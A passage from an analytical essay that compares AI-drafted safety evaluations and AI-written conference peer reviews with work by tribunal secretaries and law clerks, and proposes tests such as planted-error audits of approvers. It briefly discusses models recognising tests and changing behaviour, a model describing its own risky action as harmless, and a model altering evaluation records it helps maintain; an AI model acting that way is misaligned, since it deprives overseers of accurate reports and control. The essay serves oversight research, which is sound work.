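Teams of evaluators wrote a report on the model's dangerous abilities, and a separate internal team criticized it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided what level of safeguards the model needed. Both were removed from the raw results, which put them in a similar position to the co-arbitrators in P v Q, who trusted the drafts because they believed the chairman had worked them out. If an evaluator accepts a model's analysis without checking it, an executive may trust that analysis as if it were an expert's own work.

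Models also have other roles in these evaluations. Claude comments on Anthropic's risk assessment in a section of the company's August *Risk Report* (2026) called "Claude's review of this risk assessment." In tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that Mythos had recognized a test and changed its behavior as a result. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) takes the judge to be a model too.

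*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a critical commentary, describes most of the card as "Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no supervision from humans." This may be an overstatement, since the card also covers trials with human experts and tests by the UK AI Security Institute and several other outside groups. According to the commentary, however, outside testers had only days to do their work.

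The evaluation organization METR (2026) had a different arrangement for its summary of Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. METR disclosed this in a note at the top, but readers don't know what Anthropic changed, which matters because Anthropic had an interest in the conclusion.

### Reviews that reviewers did not write

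Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, grew suspicious of some reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference. They were unusually wordy and asked for non-standard statistical analyses. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, Neubig offered a reward to anyone who could scan the conference's submissions for AI text. The head of Pangram Labs, which makes an AI detector, replied the next day.

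Pangram classified 15,899 of the conference's 75,800 reviews (21%) as entirely AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. The company has an interest in showing that its product works. But it tested the detector on reviews from the 2022 conference, which people wrote before ChatGPT existed, and reports that it classified none of them as entirely AI-generated.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) went further and punished reviewers for using AI. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that 506 reviewers used AI in 795 reviews after agreeing not to use it at all. A person checked every flagged review. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for having their own papers considered, and the conference rejected the 497 papers they were responsible for, about 2% of all submissions.

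The 795 reviews were about 1% of the conference's total, and the organizers say their method may have caught only "some of the most egregious and careless uses." In the experiment at the same conference, a detection program found signs of AI in a much larger share of the reviews that were supposed to be free of it. Light editing with AI may explain much of the difference, but the organizers probably missed many violations.

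Machine learning conferences have also adopted rules that closely resemble those for tribunal secretaries. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose their use of AI and holds them responsible for its output. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* makes reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, whether or not they are allowed to use AI. AISTATS forbids reviewers to "delegate their judgment or critique" to a model. As in arbitration, a reviewer can delegate that judgment and still produce a review that looks normal.

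### Influence should be greatest in close cases

Court cases are a poor guide to how often people approve bad drafts. They are more useful for predicting patterns, especially when experiments or studies of clerks find the same ones.

Law clerks' politics had little effect on most US Supreme Court votes but a noticeable effect in close and important cases. An AI draft should likewise matter most when the evidence is balanced. In the tests of Mythos 5.2, a transcript counted as showing awareness of a test if it scored 6 or more. 43% of the transcripts did, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. An AI judge that scores half a point too high would rarely misclassify a transcript that deserves a 2 or a 9, but it could easily misclassify one just below the cut-off.

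A decision about safeguards can also be close. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The model's benchmark scores had roughly reached the level where they could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do it. A slight change of wording in a summary of this evidence could matter much more than it would for a model that had failed every benchmark.

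The comparison with clerks is imperfect. Clerks may have had more influence in important cases partly because they cared about those cases and argued harder. An AI model doesn't necessarily put more effort into an evaluation when the result is important, so its influence may depend on the approver's uncertainty rather than the stakes.

To test this, researchers could give approvers some evaluations with clear evidence and others with balanced evidence, and randomly vary whether the draft leans toward passing or failing. The prediction is wrong if the lean changes as many verdicts in the clear cases as in the balanced ones. Researchers should also ask for a rating on a scale, because the same small shift in every rating will change more verdicts near a cut-off. In a similar test on peer reviewers, they would need to analyze papers near the acceptance line separately, because an effect on a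 small group of borderline papers can be too small to see in average scores like those in the ICML experiment.

### Authorship tests should reveal little about the quality of review

The Hague Court of Appeal's main objection to Russia's linguists was that identifying the writer doesn't show who was in charge. The same objection applies to AI detectors. A reviewer might spend a day on a paper, list five objections and ask an AI to turn them into prose. Another might upload the paper to an AI and submit whatever comes back. A detector could correctly classify both reviews as AI-generated.

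Agarwal and colleagues recognized this limit. They wrote that they had found only that the reviewers broke the rules by using AI, and that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews.

Researchers could test the prediction by planting a flaw in a paper, letting reviewers use AI as they liked, and recording how long each reviewer spent on the paper and whether they noticed the flaw. The prediction is wrong if the detector's scores clearly separate careful reviewers from careless ones.

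An authorship test can be good evidence of carelessness if careful people have a reason not to use AI, such as a rule against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50% of careful reviewers and 60% of careless ones submit AI-written text when AI is allowed. The likelihood ratio in favor of carelessness is then only 1.2. Under a ban, most careful reviewers might comply, and the figures might fall to 5% and 40%, which gives a ratio of 8. Russia could not make this argument about the Yukos awards because many careful arbitrators use drafts by assistants.

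### Gross errors should come to light more often than slanted emphasis

The best-documented failures in the legal record are errors anyone could confirm by opening another document, such as the clause from the wrong contract in the railway award or the five nonexistent authorities in ARIHQ. Slanted emphasis is harder to expose because every sentence in a slanted draft may be true. In the Dutch experiment, judges who received memos with different emphases leaned toward different results.

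The same could happen in an evaluation of an AI model. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, but that some thought it might with powerful enough supporting software. A draft that mentioned only the unanimous answer would contain no false statement but would make the decision look easier than it was.

The person who signs may still miss the gross errors. Jeanniot, the arbitrator in ARIHQ, did not catch the invented authorities, and the doctors who reviewed AI drafts missed most of the serious mistakes. In the court cases, the losing side usually found the errors, after someone had signed. Gross errors should therefore come to light more often than slanted emphasis, but we can't count on approval to stop them.

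The court cases are weak evidence for even this modest claim. An award whose slant nobody notices won't lead to a court case, so courts would see few such awards however common they were. Researchers could test the claim by planting false figures and misleading omissions in draft evaluations, making both distort the conclusion equally, and giving approvers the original results. They should count separately what the approvers find before signing and what independent readers find afterward. If people find the omissions as often as the false figures, the claim is wrong.

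### Hidden use should usually come out by accident

P learned about the secretary's role from a misdirected email, and the sellers in Total Support learned about the assistant's draft from a bill. The Louisiana rulings became known through a dead man's letters. The discovery of AI-written reviews at ICLR similarly began with an author who found the reviews strange. The conference already required reviewers to disclose their use of AI, but nobody knew how common AI-written reviews were until Pangram scanned all the reviews.

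ICML is a counterexample, because its organizers looked for violations systematically and found hundreds. The prediction therefore applies only where nobody checks routinely. Even there, it is wrong if most of the undisclosed use that later becomes known comes to light through reviewers' own declarations rather than through leaks, odd errors or suspicious readers.

Accidental discovery is probably less likely at AI companies than in court or at a conference. An author who receives a strange review has a reason to complain and knows the paper well enough to see what is wrong. Outsiders who read a system card usually can't see the test transcripts. For example, cheema could criticize confusing wording in the Mythos 5.2 card, but that is a much weaker check than comparing the card with the results.

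### Two hundred evaluations

An invented example shows why it is hard to tell good approvers from bad ones. Suppose a model drafts 200 evaluations and 20 of them (10%) reach the wrong conclusion. Approvers correct every error they notice and change no other conclusions. The table compares three approvers.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong evaluations corrected | Wrong evaluations left | Conclusions approved unchanged |
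|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 188 of 200 (94%) |
| 35% | 7 | 13 | 193 of 200 (96.5%) |
| 0% (signs without reading) | 0 | 20 | 200 of 200 (100%) |

The approver who catches 35% of the errors, about the same share as the doctors caught, leaves 13 wrong evaluations in place, while the better approver leaves 8. But the two approve nearly the same share of conclusions, and someone who receives a single evaluation can't tell from the signature which kind of approver checked it.

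Checking a few signed evaluations afterward would not help much. If an auditor picks 20 of the 200 at random and checks them perfectly, the auditor has a 42% chance of finding no errors in the better approver's work and a 24% chance of finding none in the worse one's. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the approver is good.

The auditor would learn more by mixing 20 drafts with known errors into the approver's ordinary work. The better approver would catch 12 of them on average, and the worse one 7. If the auditor classed anyone who caught at least 10 as the better kind, that would be right about 87% of the time. Planted drafts are more informative because each one tests whether the approver notices an error, while most ordinary drafts contain none.

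### Where the comparison with secretaries and clerks fails

The example assumes that approvers miss each error independently. That is more plausible when 200 assistants write the drafts than when one model writes all of them. Suppose the model has misread the same kind of test result in all 20 wrong evaluations. An approver who understands the mistake can correct all 20, but one who would misread the result the same way will miss them all. If there is a 35% chance that the approver understands the mistake, the average number of wrong evaluations left is still 13, but the actual number is either 0 or 20.

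A repeated error is also easier to notice for someone who reads many evaluations. If 20 people each review one of the wrong drafts, and each independently has a 35% chance of spotting the problem, the chance that at least one of them does is more than 99.9%. This only helps if that person can report the error to someone who will recheck the other 19. Prisoners in Louisiana noticed long before the higher courts did that the court's denials all used the same wording, but they couldn't make anyone review the old cases.

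Opus 4.6 helped to judge itself, which clerks and secretaries rarely do. The nearest legal comparison is a judge who copies findings from one party's lawyer, but a lawyer is paid to favor a client, and a model may have no similar motive. Even without one, a weakness in the model can affect both its behavior and its assessment of that behavior. For example, a model that doesn't understand why an action is risky might take it in a test and then describe the result as harmless.

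The number of evaluations is also much greater. ICLR received 12,000 papers for its 2025 conference, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027, according to the theoretical computer science conference STOC. ICLR 2026 had about 3.9 reviews per paper, and at that rate ICLR 2027 will need about 233,000 reviews. More work doesn't necessarily make people careless, and the Louisiana judges had a fairly light caseload. But few institutions could find enough experts to give every review a second careful reading.

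On the other hand, these numbers let an AI company measure things that a court can't. The company can have two models draft the same evaluation from the same test results, give the drafts to randomly chosen approvers and see whether the approvers' conclusions differ. This would measure the model's influence directly, including any lean it applies to every draft, which the studies of law clerks would have missed.

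Software can also keep a dated record of every request and edit, which rarely exists for a secretary's work. But the record can't show how hard the evaluator thought, and the doctors often edited AI drafts without removing the serious errors. If a model helps to maintain the evaluation software, as Opus 4.6 did, the company should keep the record where the model can't alter it.

The most basic difference is what people want from the signature. Parties to an arbitration are entitled to a decision by the arbitrators they agreed to, even if a secretary would have decided the case better. People who read a safety evaluation mainly want it to be correct. If a model's evaluations were reliably more accurate than a human's, it would matter less that no human had worked through each one. But the developer would have to show the model was reliable, and could not present the signature as a second opinion.

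### When a score counts as the decision

The Hague Court of Appeal in Yukos and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) took very different views of preparatory work. According to Puertas and Álvarez, the Hague court would have found a serious breach if the arbitrators had delegated substantive decisions to their assistant or given him final responsibility for part of the awards. Drafts that the arbitrators had taken responsibility for did not amount to such a breach.

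The European case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It said it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions come with safeguards, such as the right to have a human intervene. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU had to decide whether calculating a credit score was already such a decision, or whether only the bank that used the score made one.

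The court held that the score itself counts as the decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the ruling relied on this description, and that it had been unclear whether a score could be a decision.

The court also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score as an automated decision. The bank might have to explain the score, but generally could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. An executive who approves an AI-drafted evaluation without being able to explain the result would leave the people it affects in a similar position.

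The two tests require different evidence. Under the Hague test, a challenger has to find out what the arbitrators did with the drafts, which is nearly impossible when their deliberations are secret. The CJEU looked at how strongly the outcome depended on the score. Outsiders can study this without knowing how anyone reasoned, if they can compare enough scores with the decisions that followed.

A simple agreement rate would be as misleading for AI-drafted evaluations as it was for law clerks' advice on which cases the US Supreme Court should hear. In the invented example, even the approver who catches 60% of the errors leaves 94% of the conclusions unchanged. Someone who saw only the 94% might think the model determines the conclusions. A more useful measure is how often the signatory follows strong evidence when the draft conflicts with it. If the signatory does so in most of those cases,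 the draft alone does not determine the decision.

The consequences of the rulings also help explain why the courts set such different thresholds. If the Hague court had accepted Russia's argument, it would have annulled awards worth $50 billion. The CJEU's ruling requires a credit agency to satisfy one of the legal exceptions and provide safeguards. A court can reasonably require less proof before giving someone an explanation than before annulling an award.

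The European rule protects individuals against automated processing of their personal data, so it would not cover most safety evaluations of AI models or reviews of scientific papers. It is more relevant to evaluations of people. For example, an employer who rejects nearly everyone with a low AI score might not escape the rule just because a manager signs each rejection.

### What safeguards can do

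STOC's rules for its 2027 conference include an unusual test of whether people understand the work they sign. Authors may use AI, but they must submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them appears on screen and explains the paper. AI may help prepare the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor.

The reasoning behind the rule is the same as that of judges who say some opinions "won't write." An author who learns from an AI tool how the proof works, and can then explain it, has done what the organizers want. But the talk doesn't show that the author checked every step, and if it is recorded, nobody can ask the author about the weakest part of the proof.

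The burden on reviewers would be manageable. STOC listed 1,665 submissions in November 2026. If each had a video of the required length and the 99 program committee members divided the videos among themselves, each member would have roughly six to eight hours to watch. Smaller institutions could instead ask for explanations of a random sample of evaluations. For example, an outside evaluator could ask a company's safety officer which results supported a conclusion and which result would have changed it. The officer should know in advance that they might be questioned, because accountability experiments found that people think more critically if, before they commit to a view, they expect to be questioned about it.

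STOC also names the authors, posts their papers publicly and limits each author to five submissions. After about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years, its organizers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. They received slightly more than 1,600, so the rules did not keep the volume close to its old level, though it might have been higher without them. Public posting may be more useful because it lets other experts look for errors.

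Many institutions rely on disclosure. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that their conference on fairness and accountability in computing banned AI-written text from papers in 2026 but will allow it in 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility. STOC requires reviewers to describe how they used AI in each review. Readers who see a disclosure know to ask how someone checked the text. But hundreds of ICML reviewers used AI after explicitly promising not to, so an institution can't rely on declarations alone.

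Records are better evidence than declarations. The position paper track of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, requires authors whose papers show significant AI involvement to provide an audit trail proving that they followed the rules. The organizers expect such records to become standard. A similar record of an evaluation should include the conclusion the evaluator reached before seeing the draft, the draft itself and the signed version. METR and Anthropic could make their arrangement more informative by publishing METR's first draft, or at least a list of the substantive changes.

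Some rules try to keep AI out of the judgment itself. According to *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, even ICML's permissive policy forbids reviewers from asking a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, key points for the review or an outline. This resembles the advice in P v Q that it is safest not to ask a secretary for a view on the merits. The rule covers the stage where influence is probably greatest, but it is hard to enforce because reviewers who ask for a list of weaknesses and then write the review themselves may leave no trace in the text.

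Woodruff's *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* describes a voluntary experiment for the 2026 conference in which an AI tool checked papers for mathematical errors before submission. Only the authors saw the comments. They knew the work best and could ignore bad comments, and the committee could form its own view without first reading the AI's opinion. Similarly, an AI company could have a model comment on an evaluation after a human has written it, then have a different person check any changes.

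Planting errors in drafts is the most direct test of whether approval works, because it measures how often approvers notice that a draft is wrong. The organizers would have to include misleading omissions as well as false figures, and remove every altered draft before anyone relied on it. Approvers also need enough time and the authority to reject a draft or delay a release. If a company punishes people for using that authority, it can't infer from a good score on planted errors how they will respond to real ones.
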